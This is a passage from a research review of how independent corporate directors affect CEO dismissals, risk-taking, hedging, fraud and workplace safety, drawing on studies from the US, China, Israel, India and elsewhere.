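Directors did more than their votes show. They asked for more information on 8% of items and took the initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to follow the chief executive. One board would not approve an expensive early-retirement plan until it had seen who would qualify and which jobs the company would refill. Directors also argued before votes more often than they voted differently from one another.

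Two of the boards thought the proposed annual budget was far too high. One sent it back and demanded large cuts. The other approved it unchanged after its chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence.

The minutes also show that four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive that year or were doing so, and that in at least two cases the board had pushed out someone who appeared to leave by choice. Studies that rely on press reports, including Guo and Masulis's, so probably undercount forced exits.

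These companies were unusual in that ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on how the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active. The researchers also could not see what directors and chief executives settled in private.

China has a much larger record, because its regulator has made listed companies disclose how independent directors vote since 2004. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers all 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. These came from about 0.6% of board meetings. About 92% of the proposals passed anyway, partly because the median board had nine members and only three were independent, so all three could object and still lose six to three.

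To find out which directors object, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain the results. The results apply only to boards that split. Directors with bigger reputations, measured by press coverage and the number of boards they sat on, objected more often. Lawyers were the most likely to object, and chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely.

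Chinese independent directors may serve at most two three-year terms, so only those in their first term can hope for reappointment. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to object than second-term directors. Of the directors who dissented, 44.6% were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of the others, though dissenters later gained more seats at other companies. Fama and Jensen's reputation incentive therefore exists, but it competes with the wish to stay on good terms with management.

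An independent director's objection in China can matter even when it fails to stop a proposal. Shares in the companies fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, banks lent them less afterwards, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. These effects depend on the public learning about the vote, and an American director's vote against a proposal in a closed meeting normally stays private.

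Directors can also object by leaving. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* studies a Chinese law that sharply raised the penalties for failing to detect false accounts. More directors resigned after the law changed, especially from companies more likely to have misreported. Often a director had objected to a financial-reporting proposal shortly before the resignation. Heavier liability may therefore lead cautious directors to leave the boards that most need them.

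A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because it could come from a weak board or a feared one. Jiang and colleagues point out that managers who want to avoid an objection are less likely to put a dubious proposal to directors who would resist it. If that happens often, strict boards will change what managers do while recording few refusals. The Israeli minutes offer some support for this, since directors got budgets and plans revised before a final vote. But the minutes also include the strategic partner case, in which the board had no decision left to influence.

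### Why directors who pass the legal test side with management

Some directors who pass the usual independence test owe their seats to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, count a director as co-opted if the director joined after the current chief executive took office. They studied the roughly 1,500 companies in the main Standard & Poor's share indexes from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of a board's directors passed the independence test, but 47% of all its directors were co-opted.

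Boards with more co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office, were less likely to force out a chief executive over poor share returns. When the co-opted share of a board rose by 32 percentage points from its average, about three seats on a ten-person board, the link between poor returns and forced exits weakened by almost two-thirds. Chief executives with such boards also earned about 7% more, or roughly $345,000 a year, but their pay was not tied more closely to results. Once Coles and colleagues took co-option into account, the ordinary measure of independence explained little about dismissals. Boards with more independent directors who had served since before the chief executive arrived, and so had usually helped to hire that person, tended to be stricter.

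Causation could partly run the other way, since a successful chief executive keeps the job longer and so accumulates more appointees. Coles and colleagues controlled for performance and time in office, and got similar results with a version of their measure that removed the effect of tenure. They also ran a test based on the 2003 listing rules. Noncompliant firms generally complied by appointing new independent directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive, so the rules raised co-option and independence together. The main findings largely held up in that test.

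Guo and Masulis found stricter discipline at the companies that had to appoint new outsiders, even though those outsiders would count as co-opted on arrival. A likely explanation is that a co-opted outsider is still freer to act than an employee, and the influence of employees and other insiders had shrunk. The rules also took chief executives off nominating committees, so directors appointed later may have owed them less. The date a director joined is therefore only a rough guide to loyalty.

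Weaker discipline of chief executives isn't always bad for a company. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted boards to more innovation, mainly because of their co-opted independent directors, and suggests that managers take on uncertain projects more readily when one failure won't get them fired. Cornelli and Karakaş (2013), in *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, studied companies bought out by private-equity funds. When the funds replaced outside directors with their own people, chief executives left less often and their exits depended less on performance, yet operating results improved. The new directors represented the owner and may have known the business well enough to judge whether the chief executive was to blame for poor results. Dismissal rates measure how strict a board is, which is only one part of how well it oversees a company.

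Social ties of the kind Hwang and Kim counted are another reason for leniency. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, extended the idea to directors who share a friend with the chief executive. Both direct friendships and indirect links were associated with fewer forced exits, but only indirect links were associated with higher pay. Balsam and colleagues suggest that directors who are visibly friends with the chief executive limit pay for fear of public outrage.

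In China, relationships also affected votes. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* reports that directors were more likely to object after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before.

Directors may also defer to a chief executive they have no ties to. *Powerful Independent Directors* (Fogel, Ma and Morck, 2021) compares directors with the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. About two-thirds of those participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. When a second psychologist came in, criticised the experiment and left, the participants stopped obeying. Fogel and colleagues argue that boards likewise go along with the chief executive until someone of comparable standing disagrees.

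One study of American companies from 1998 to 2009 measured directors' standing by their connections to other directors and executives. Companies dismissed more chief executives after poor results when most of the board was independent and most of those independent directors were exceptionally well connected. Such directors may prefer companies that are already well run, so this correlation doesn't show that they caused the dismissals. The result fits the Chinese finding that directors with bigger reputations object more.

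Chief executives can adapt to an independent board too. Kim and Lu (2015), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that after the 2003 rules, chief executives at noncompliant firms filled more of the four highest-ranking posts below them with their own appointees. The new executives were more likely to have worked, studied or belonged to clubs with the chief executive. Most executives who dropped out of the top four stayed at the company in lower positions.

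This happened only where the chief executive had not gained more social ties to the independent directors. Kim and Lu conclude that friends in management and friends on the board are substitutes for each other. To check whether Sarbanes-Oxley had caused the change, they looked at controlled companies, which had to follow the Act but not the independent-majority rule. Their conclusion held.

Kim and Lu's explanation is that other senior executives also know what is going on and can tell the board. A chief executive who wants to keep something from newly independent directors needs those colleagues to stay quiet, and people who owe the chief executive their jobs are more likely to do so. Closer ties among the executives were associated with better operating performance at companies that outsiders could not easily learn about, perhaps because the executives could share what they knew and decide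 faster. There was no such association where information was easy to get, as one would expect if the ties served mainly to protect the chief executive.

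## Do independent boards make companies take less risk?

Guo and Masulis found that boards became more willing to dismiss chief executives for poor results after the 2003 listing rules. That pressure might lead chief executives to avoid risks that could get them dismissed, or to take risks that a lenient board had let them avoid. Researchers have used the same rules to test which happens, and have reached opposite conclusions about share-price swings, cash and hedging.

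### Whose risk, and how to measure it

Managers, shareholders and lenders want different amounts of risk. A shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies loses little if one fails, but that company's chief executive loses a job. Jiraporn and Lee point out in *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* that this difference can make managers more cautious than shareholders want, while pay that depends on results can make them too reckless.

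Lenders are the most cautious, because they get no more than they are owed however well the company does. Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 million and must choose between two projects. The safe project would certainly leave the company worth $100 million. The risky one has equal chances of leaving it worth $160 million or $20 million.

| | Lenders get ($ million) | Shareholders get ($ million) |
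|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 80 | 20 |
| Risky project, if it succeeds | 80 | 80 |
| Risky project, if it fails | 20 | 0 |
| Risky project, on average | 50 | 40 |

The risky project is worth less in total, $90 million on average against $100 million, but it doubles the shareholders' expected payoff because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. A board that served only the shareholders would choose it.

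Nobody can observe how much risk a company takes, so researchers rely on several stand-ins:

- **Share-price volatility** is how widely a share's daily returns swing around their average. Part of it follows the whole market, and the rest is specific to the company.
- **Profit volatility** is how much profits swing from year to year.
- **Debt** adds risk, because interest falls due in bad years as well as good ones.
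- **Cash** reduces risk by helping a company to survive a bad year.
- **Hedging** reduces risk. An airline hedges, for example, when it buys a contract that pays out if fuel prices rise.
- **Acquisitions** can go either way. A bad purchase can sink the buyer, but owning several unrelated businesses also makes total profits steadier.
- **Research spending** usually adds risk, because most of the payoff is distant and uncertain.

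### Share prices: a large fall or a small rise

In *How do independent directors influence corporate risk-taking?* (2018), Jiraporn and Lee compare noncompliant firms with compliant ones and estimate that the change cut total volatility by 24.87% and company-specific volatility by 12.60%. They conclude that independent directors stop managers from taking excessive risks.

Bradley and Chen (2014), in *Does Board Independence Reduce the Cost of Debt?*, used the same reforms and also measured the volatility of daily returns, finding a relative increase at noncompliant firms. Their data cover the 1,500 companies in the main Standard & Poor's indexes from 1996 to 2005, and they gave more weight to compliant firms that resembled the noncompliant ones. Volatility fell almost everywhere after 2002, but it ended up about 4% higher at noncompliant firms than if it had changed as it did at compliant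 firms.

A fall of 24.87% is hard to believe. In Bradley and Chen's raw figures, volatility dropped by about 21% at compliant firms and 20% at noncompliant ones between 2002 and 2005. If new directors had cut volatility by a further 24.87%, the total drop at the companies they joined would have been about 40%. Bradley and Chen also count companies that lacked only a fully independent audit committee as noncompliant, which would dilute a big effect at companies without an independent majority. But 97 of their 224 noncompliant firms lacked a majority, and a fall of that size at those 97 alone should have been easy to see.

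Jiraporn and Lee's two estimates are also somewhat hard to reconcile. The variance of a share's returns, which is the square of their volatility, is the sum of a market-related part and a company-specific part. Suppose each part made up half of the variance before the reforms. If total volatility then fell by 24.87% and company-specific volatility by only 12.60%, market-related volatility must have fallen by about 40%. Directors can weaken a company's link to the market, for instance by having it borrow less, but it would be odd if that were the main effect of directors the exchanges had brought in to supervise managers.

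Bradley and Chen's estimate also has problems. Its t-statistic of 2.1 passes the usual test for statistical significance, but not the stricter one that suits a reform researchers have used in so many studies. Bradley and Chen also sorted companies by their boards in 2002, when some had already begun to change them, and counted a company as noncompliant only if its board later became more independent. A company's performance may have influenced whether its board made that change.

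They also appear to understate their result. They report that one more independent director raises volatility by 0.64%, a figure they got by dividing by the average of the logarithm of volatility. A change in a logarithm is already a proportional change, so the division is unnecessary, and without it the figure is about 2.4%.

An earlier study by Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found less risk-taking after the reforms. Bradley and Chen attribute the difference partly to that study's dating of the change, because it sorted companies by their 2001 boards, and to its failure to match similar companies. But Guo and Masulis also chose 2001, to rule out early reactions. The American share-price evidence is therefore compatible with a small effect in either direction and gives no good reason to expect a large one.

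### Swings in profits

*Board independence and the variability of firm performance* (2018) reports that after the 2003 listing rules, noncompliant firms became steadier on nine measures, including share returns, profits relative to assets, capital spending and the frequency of acquisitions. The proposed explanation is that a chief executive with more power over the board can push through more extreme decisions, good and bad, while a stronger board has to be persuaded and tends to settle on less extreme ones.

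Some of the nine measures have little to do with business risk. Analysts' forecasts, for example, may become more accurate because a company publishes better accounts, even if it runs its business as before. The share-return result also conflicts with Bradley and Chen's.

Guo and Masulis found that noncompliant firms were more volatile to begin with, which can make independent boards appear to reduce risk. If the typical daily swing is 4% at noncompliant firms and 3% at compliant ones, a calmer market that cuts both by a quarter lowers the first by 1 percentage point and the second by 0.75. A study that compares percentage points would find that independent boards had reduced risk, although the proportional fall was identical. Bradley and Chen avoided this problem by comparing logarithms.

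Evidence from India suggests that independent boards lead companies to take more risk. *Corporate governance reform and risk-taking* (Koirala, Neupane and colleagues, 2020) examines how Clause 49, which required more independent directors, affected 3,839 listed companies outside finance between 2000 and 2007. It focuses on a 2004 law that enforced the clause with criminal penalties and fines of up to 250 million rupees per violation. The clause applied to companies whose shareholders had at some point paid in at least 30 million rupees for their shares, so the researchers compared companies above and below that threshold.

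After 2004, profits varied more at the companies above the threshold, which also invested more in fixed assets and research. The result held when Koirala and colleagues paired 171 affected companies with similar unaffected ones, and it did not appear when they pretended the law had changed in 2002 or 2006. The increase was larger where the founding shareholders held more of the company. Such owners often have most of their wealth in one business and may enjoy private benefits from controlling it, so they have reasons to avoid risk that small shareholders don't have.

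The Indian study, however, is evidence about a package of rules backed by serious penalties, and does not isolate independent directors. Clause 49 also strengthened audit committees and made chief executives or finance chiefs certify the accounts. The affected companies also attracted more foreign investors, who may have made risky projects cheaper to fund. Koirala and colleagues found no significant effect on risk from the clause's introduction in 2000. They attribute this to weak enforcement, since Indian exchanges delisted 1,245 companies from 2000 to 2007, none of them for breaking the clause.

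### Cash, acquisitions and research

How a company uses its money should be easier to interpret than its share price, because directors vote on budgets and large purchases. Lie and Yang (2016), in *Board Independence, Corporate Spending, and Cash Holdings*, followed 951 American companies from 1996 to 2009, excluding banks and utilities. After the 2003 listing rules, cash as a share of total assets rose 1.9 percentage points more at noncompliant firms than at compliant ones. The average company held 16.2% of its assets in cash, so this was an increase of nearly 12%.

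Noncompliant firms got part of the money by cutting their spending on acquisitions, which fell by about a third of the average level relative to compliant firms. Their capital spending did not change significantly, and their research spending rose slightly, though that increase was only marginally significant.

The changes were largest where analysts could predict a company's earnings accurately, which Lie and Yang take as a sign that outsiders can easily learn about the company. Cash rose by 18.5% at those companies and by a statistically insignificant 3.7% at the others. Investors' reactions to the acquisitions that the easily understood companies still made were also about one percentage point better, as one would expect if directors had blocked the worst deals. Noncompliant firms that were harder to learn about raised their dividends instead. Lie and Yang suggest that directors who cannot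 judge individual projects ask managers to return money to shareholders.

Those spending changes have mixed effects on risk. Holding more cash makes a company safer, spending more on research makes it riskier, and making fewer acquisitions could do either.

Bradley and Chen again found the opposite for cash. Noncompliant firms ended up with about 13% less cash relative to assets than the change at compliant firms would predict, though this was only marginally significant. Debt increased, but the increase was clearly significant only after they dropped some control variables. Research spending did not change significantly.

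Lie and Yang's estimate is statistically stronger, but cash had been growing more slowly at noncompliant firms than at the comparison firms in the years before the rules. Lie and Yang argue that this makes an increase harder to find. It could also mean that the noncompliant firms would have rebuilt their cash regardless of who sat on the board.

Patents give some idea of what a company's research spending produces. Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, found that companies that moved to independent boards after the rule changes obtained more patents and received more citations to them in total. But these companies concentrated on familiar and crowded areas of technology, and most of the extra citations went to moderately cited patents. The numbers of uncited and highly cited patents did not change significantly.

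If a company were taking bigger technical gambles, both failures and breakthroughs should become more common. The patent evidence therefore suggests that independent boards encourage more predictable research, perhaps because outside directors find such research easier to judge. Citations are a rough measure of importance, and a company can patent more without inventing more. Still, the result shows why higher research spending doesn't by itself mean that a company is taking more risk.

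### Hedging

A company that sells abroad loses money when foreign currencies fall, and it can buy contracts that offset the loss. This hedging costs money, and shareholders who own many companies may not need it, because a currency movement that hurts one company often helps another. A chief executive whose wealth is in the company's shares has more reason to want it.

Huang, Peyer and Segal (2013), in *Do Firms Hedge Optimally?*, found that non-financial companies reduced their financial hedging when the listing rules forced them to change their boards. Most of the reduction came at companies with signs of a conflict of interest, such as a chief executive who owned a lot of shares or a history of backdating share options (pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower).

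New outside directors might also have cut hedging because they did not understand it. Huang and colleagues tested this by looking at companies that also had to add a financial expert to the board. Hedging changed no differently at those companies than at companies that already had an expert, which is evidence against this explanation. While regulators were still debating the rules, share prices also rose more at noncompliant companies that hedged. Investors may have expected the new boards to stop wasteful hedging, although they could have been reacting to other benefits of the rules.

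In *Mandatory Governance Reform and Corporate Risk Management*, Hege, Huston and Laing (2021) found the opposite for currency risk at large American companies. They scored each company on ten governance practices that the reforms made compulsory. A typical improvement in the score between 2002 and 2007 was associated with a 52% increase in mentions of currency contracts and a 20% fall in the company's exposure to exchange rates. The score covers more than independent directors, so the two studies did not measure quite the same change.

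Hege and colleagues also found that hedging increased more where the chief executive held many share options. An option becomes more valuable when the share price rises but cannot be worth less than zero, so its holder gains from big swings and has little reason to hedge. They found a weaker effect in the opposite direction where the chief executive owned many shares outright. That fits Huang and colleagues' finding that hedging fell most where chief executives had large shareholdings.

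### What lenders charge

A company's lenders bear some of its risk, so the interest they demand reflects how they expect a change in its board to affect them. Bradley and Chen found that, on average, the forced changes in boards had no significant effect on the extra interest that a company's bonds paid over government bonds.

The average combined opposite results for companies with weaker and stronger credit ratings. Among weakly rated companies, the extra interest rose by 0.8 percentage points more at noncompliant firms than at compliant ones. Among strongly rated companies, it fell by about 0.3 points more, though this result was only marginally significant. Bradley and Chen calculated that replacing one non-independent director with an independent one raised the extra interest by about 19% at the average weakly rated company and lowered it by about 17% at the average strongly rated one.

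Their explanation is that independent directors help lenders by improving the company's accounts and curbing waste, but hurt them by favouring shareholders when the two groups' interests conflict. The conflict is small at a healthy company, which will repay its debts under almost any plan, but large at a company close to bankruptcy, where shareholders have little left to lose, as in the example of the two projects.

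The evidence is thin because the bond data include only 71 noncompliant firms. The estimated effect of a single director is also suspiciously large, given how little the same change raised share volatility in the study. But the pattern held across several ways of measuring companies' financial strength and matching them with other companies, and it is the clearest example of independent directors making a company riskier for people other than its shareholders.

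### Banks in the financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 revealed which banks had taken risks that could ruin them. The evidence from it on boards and risk-taking is correlational, because no rule change had forced some banks to alter their boards shortly beforehand.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, report that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally did worse between July 2007 and December 2008. Their measure covers several board features that governance ratings treat as good, not only independence. Investors had favoured the banks that later lost most. In a 2009 working-paper version covering 98 banks, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, the worst-performing quarter lost 87% of their value on average in the crisis after gaining 33% in 2006. The best-performing quarter lost 17% after gaining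 8%.

Beltratti and Stulz suggest that boards keen to please shareholders encouraged risks that looked profitable at the time. If independent directors in particular did this, banks with more of them should have taken more risk before the crisis.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 large banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries. Firms whose boards were more independent had worse share returns in the crisis, but they had not taken more risk beforehand, judged by their share volatility and estimated chance of default. Firms with more of their shares held by investment funds and other institutions had taken more risk. The pressure for risk therefore seems to have come more from large investors than from independent directors.

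Shareholders lost more at firms with more independent boards because those firms raised more money during the crisis by selling new shares. Selling shares is expensive when their price is low, and much of the benefit goes to lenders. If a bank owes $80 million and would otherwise end up with only $60 million, the first $20 million of new money goes to its lenders. When firms announced such share sales, their share prices fell, and so did the cost of insuring their debts against default. Once Erkens and colleagues left out the firms that had raised money this way, board independence was no longer significantly linked to returns. Firms that raised money were also less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than similar firms that did not.

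Erkens and colleagues counted every director without an executive job as independent, including former staff and business partners. By that loose definition, 85% of directors at the American firms were independent, so the study provides little evidence about boards with few or no outsiders.

### Do boards give shareholders the risk they want?

Independent directors may move a company towards the level of risk its shareholders prefer, which might explain why risk rises in some studies and falls in others. Risk would fall where managers had been taking more risk than shareholders wanted, and rise where they had been taking less.

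This idea is useful only if researchers can tell which way managers were leaning before the board changed. Otherwise it fits any result. The hedging studies come closest to a fair test, because researchers can make a prediction from a chief executive's shares and options, and hedging moved broadly as predicted. Lie and Yang's results also fit. Managers tend to like acquisitions, which bring them power and higher pay, and to dislike research spending, which lowers this year's profits. Noncompliant firms cut acquisitions and, on weaker evidence, increased research.

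Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues, in *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?*, found that noncompliant firms also cut their social-responsibility activities, such as environmental or community projects, relative to compliant ones. They explain the cuts by arguing that managers overspend on these activities to protect themselves from risks specific to their own company, which matter less to investors who own shares in many companies.

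But the idea can't settle the dispute over share prices. Jiraporn and Lee, like Bradley and Chen, estimated the average effect of the same American reforms on the same kind of volatility. Depending on whether more managers had been timid or reckless, that average could have been positive or negative, but not both, so at least one estimate is wrong. The most likely reasons are the choice of companies and the method of comparison.

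During the 2008 crisis, banks with more outside directors sold more shares at low prices, even though this hurt existing shareholders. Those directors may have been protecting their own reputations from the damage of a bankruptcy, or responding to regulators. Independent directors may therefore do little to limit risk in good times but put survival first when the company is in danger. That would benefit lenders and the public, but the evidence is one correlational study of a single crisis.

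There is reasonable evidence that independent directors push companies toward the level of risk shareholders want in particular decisions, such as hedging and acquisitions, but nobody has shown that they do so for a company's risk as a whole.

### Rare disasters

These measures would reveal little about a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose each company has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and independent directors halve that chance. Among 200 noncompliant firms over five years, researchers should expect an average of 1 disaster without the new directors and 0.5 with them, a difference too small to detect however careful their method.

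Share prices don't fill this gap, because they can stay high while the danger grows. In 2006, investors rewarded many banks for activities that nearly destroyed them soon afterwards. A board can also make profits steadier by cancelling small experiments while keeping one activity that could go disastrously wrong.

Share prices also leave out most of the harm a company does to others. If a company worth $1 billion causes $50 billion of damage, its shareholders can lose only their $1 billion, and everyone else bears the rest. Erkens and colleagues note that shareholders of financial firms may prefer more risk because they don't bear the social costs of a collapse. Studies of workplace injuries and unsafe products come closer to measuring harm to outsiders, though they too mostly cover accidents that happen often enough to count.

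## Do independent boards reduce fraud, injuries and unsafe products?

Fraud, workplace injuries and product lawsuits happen often enough for researchers to count them. Injuries and dangerous products also harm people who cannot vote for directors, so researchers can use them to test whether outsiders on a board protect anyone besides shareholders. The evidence that the new rules reduced fraud is weak, while the evidence that they reduced injuries is better but disputed. The reductions in injuries came mainly at companies whose large shareholders cared about safety.

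### The frauds that came to light

A study of American corporate frauds from 1978 to 2001 found fewer of them at companies with more independent directors, both on the whole board and on its audit and pay committees. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) combined 135 studies from more than 20 countries and found that misconduct was generally less common where boards were more independent. The link was stronger in less corrupt countries.

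In *Corporate Crime in European Emerging Markets*, Iwasaki and Kočenda found that crime was more common at companies with more independent boards. They studied 18,187 companies in 17 countries, of which 872 committed a total of 1,734 crimes between 2020 and 2023. Iwasaki and Kočenda suspect that some of the directors were independent only in name. Companies in trouble with prosecutors may also add outsiders to repair their reputations.

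If honest managers are more willing to accept outside directors, most of the 135 correlations would share the same error, and combining them wouldn't remove it.

The usual definition of independence may also hide part of the effect. *In Search of Board Independence* (Houston, Lee and Shan, 2016) studied S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2012, counting a fraud when investors brought a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group. The share of independent directors made little difference to the chance of a fraud suit, but replacing another non-executive with a former employee on a ten-person board raised it by about 2 percentage points, against an average of 10%. The risk was especially high when the company classified the former employee as independent, which the NYSE permits three years after the person leaves. Outside consultants on the board, whose business ties can disqualify them as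 independent, were linked to less fraud.

A simple count from before and after the reforms is also discouraging. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun (2018), in *Do Independent Directors Curb Financial Fraud?*, counted class actions over financial fraud that companies settled for at least $10 million, a threshold meant to exclude flimsy suits. There were an average of 42.4 a year both from 1996 to 2000 and from 2003 to 2008. The average yearly settlement total barely changed, from $3.3 billion to $3.1 billion.

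Avci and colleagues left out 2001 and 2002 as abnormal years, and 13 later cases were still open. More importantly, they had no comparison group. The later period includes the start of the financial crisis, which might have produced more fraud suits if boards had not changed. Their count is good evidence only that the reforms did not end large frauds.

### The frauds nobody found

All of these researchers counted only the frauds that somebody discovered or alleged. The number they see is

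detected frauds = frauds committed × share detected

Researchers can count only the frauds that come to light, so they can misjudge a board's effect. Suppose 1,000 companies commit 100 frauds a year and 30% are detected, so researchers count 30. New independent directors then deter a quarter of the frauds, leaving 75, and raise the share detected to 40% by asking more questions. Researchers still count 30 and conclude that the directors had no effect. They can also make the opposite mistake, because a board that discourages questions can reduce the number of frauds detected without reducing the number committed.

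Difference-in-differences solves only part of this problem. If the SEC hires more investigators, they should find more fraud at both noncompliant and compliant firms, so the comparison removes the increase. It can't remove an increase in detection caused by the new directors, because that happens only at the noncompliant firms.

Undetected wrongdoing may be extensive. Houston and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 73% of 3,500 employees said they had seen misconduct in the previous year. That figure can't be compared directly with the number of lawsuits, because misconduct covers far more than fraud and many employees may have seen the same incident.

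Counts also depend on how readily people sue and where researchers look. Malm and Mobbs (2016), in *Independent Directors and Corporate Litigation*, searched a legal database for suits against the 1,500 companies in the main Standard & Poor's indexes. They found about 19 securities suits a year from 1996 to 2000 and 100 a year from 2003 to 2008. Avci and colleagues' count of large settlements stayed flat over the same years, so fraud probably did not increase fivefold. Investors may have sued more often over smaller matters, or the database may have become more complete.

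### Signs in the accounts

Fraud studies can miss cases that were never caught, so some researchers instead look for signs of earnings management in published accounts. Earnings management means using the discretion that accounting rules allow to make profits look better or smoother than they are, for example by delaying the recognition of a loss. Much of it is legal. Researchers estimate it largely from gaps between reported profits and cash flow that a company's circumstances don't explain.

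In December 1999, before Enron's collapse, the SEC approved a requirement that listed companies have an audit committee of at least three directors, all independent. This is the cleanest rule change to study because it dealt only with audit committees and no particular company's scandal had prompted it. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee*, followed 1,122 non-financial companies and found no improvement in financial reporting at those that had to change their committees.

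Share prices showed a similar result. On days when the rule became more likely, shares in noncompliant companies did no better than others, even when those companies had poor accounts and so had the most to gain from better supervision. Kim and Klein tested whether this was because investors had seen the rule coming, or because companies had merely moved existing independent directors onto the committee, but neither explanation fitted the evidence well.

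The change in 1999 was fairly small, however. The exchanges already required large companies' audit committees to have a majority of independent members, although they had not defined independence. Companies therefore often had to replace only one or two directors who had ties to them, so the new rule's failure is little evidence about the effect of adding independent directors to a board where outsiders had been a minority.

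The 2003 listing rules were a stronger test. In *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?*, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2015) studied 1,587 companies from 2000 to 2005 and found that earnings management did not fall significantly on average at firms that the rules forced to appoint an independent majority. It did fall where outsiders could easily learn about the company, and Chen and colleagues conclude that independent directors monitor better when more information is available.

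*Regulatory Reforms on Independent Directors and Earnings Management of Listed Firms* reports the same pattern after a reform in Thailand, using data on 305 companies from 2007 to 2011. Earnings management did not differ on average, but it fell significantly at noncompliant companies that were easy to learn about. Finding the pattern again under another country's rules makes coincidence less likely, although the Thai sample is small.

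Independent directors may also get a company to tell investors more. In *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, a draft of a study published in 2014, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012) studied 1,892 companies. About 30% did not meet the majority rule in 2000. Over the next four years, the average share of independent directors at those companies rose by 43%, mostly because outsiders replaced insiders.

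Armstrong and colleagues' main measure comes from share trading. Share dealers lose money when they trade with people who know more about the company, so they protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. The researchers estimated how much of the gap comes from this fear and found that this part shrank when boards became more independent. Managers also published more frequent and more precise profit forecasts, and large investment institutions bought more of the shares.

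Armstrong and colleagues also examined the quality of the accounts themselves and found no clear improvement. Entrenched managers, meaning those who owned many shares or had been in charge when most of the independent directors joined, issued fewer and vaguer forecasts as their boards became more independent. This is close to what Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards predicts.

Armstrong and colleagues used the rules as an instrument, the method that Atanasov and Black criticised in Duchin and colleagues' work. One of those criticisms is weaker here, because the rule requiring a majority of independent directors clearly changed boards. The other still applies, because noncompliant firms may already have been changing differently from compliant ones.

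### What independent directors did with their own shares

Directors' votes are usually private, but American directors must report their trades in their company's shares. *The Elusive Monitoring Function of Independent Directors* (Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, 2018) examines trades made while companies were allegedly misleading investors, in cases that ended in large settlements. Independent directors, like executives, sold heavily during these periods and made large abnormal profits. A director who was trying to stop a fraud should not have been selling heavily while the fraud kept the share price up.

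Avci and colleagues found similar behaviour in directors' pay. Some companies made share options more valuable by backdating them, granting them just before good news or waiting until just after bad news. On options that companies reported late, these techniques raised outside directors' pay by 10.3% and management's by 14.9% from 2003 to 2006. From 2007 to 2014, outside directors gained more than management, at 7.5% against 4.1%.

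Avci and colleagues interpret the share sales as evidence that management had co-opted the independent directors. They also suggest that outsiders lack the information to uncover a well-hidden fraud. The two explanations are hard to apply to the same director, because anyone who sold to profit from a fraud must have known something was wrong. Some directors could have sold simply because the price was high, without knowing why it was.

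The sample also includes only companies where, according to the plaintiffs, supervision had already failed, so it leaves out boards that stopped a fraud early. The trades show that independent directors can be tempted in the same ways as management when things go wrong, but not how often independent boards let things go wrong.

### Injuries at work

Lixiong Guo, who with Masulis found more dismissals after the 2003 rules, later used the same reform to study workplace injuries with Zhiyan Wang. Their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, covers 1996 to 2008, when American private companies reported about 4.9 million non-fatal injuries and more than 5,700 deaths a year. They linked records for individual workplaces, such as factories and warehouses, to the parent company's board.

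Guo and Wang's sample contained 377 parent companies, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The rules forced 88 of them, with nearly 1,600 workplaces, to move to an independent board. The other companies, with more than 4,100 workplaces, already had one. The sample included almost 35,000 yearly observations.

After the rules, the rate of injuries and illnesses fell more at noncompliant firms' workplaces than at compliant firms' workplaces, by a difference equal to 9% of the sample average. The chance of breaking federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average, so if 20% of workplaces had broken the standards in a typical year, the fall would have been 3.4 percentage points. Switching to a fully independent audit committee also made workplaces considerably safer.

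Guo and Wang identify two ways directors may have achieved this. Noncompliant firms increased safety spending relative to sales and assets, and they became more likely to tie part of the chief executive's pay to safety targets.

Their explanation is that managers skip some safety spending that would pay for itself, because the cost falls on this year's profits. Suppose a machine guard costs $1 million and prevents ten injuries, each of which would cost the company $150,000 and the injured worker another $300,000. The guard saves the company $1.5 million, so a director who answers to shareholders should insist on it. A second guard also costs $1 million but prevents only four injuries, saving the company $600,000 and the workers $1.2 million. Society would be better off with the second guard, but a director who served only shareholders would refuse it because they would lose $400,000.

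The results fit this account. The gains came mainly at companies where long-term, employee-friendly investment funds held an above-median share of the stock. They were larger where the company faced more risk of labour lawsuits or got more press attention, as one would expect if directors were protecting their reputations. They were smaller where unions were strong or where competition was tough, as it is among AI developers. Guo and Wang argue that unions and competition already limit how far managers can neglect safety, which leaves less for directors to correct.

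It also helps to explain why noncompliant firms cut their social-responsibility spending in Chintrakarn and colleagues' study while their workplaces became safer. Shareholders may have wanted both changes. If so, workers benefited because their interests happened to match the shareholders'.

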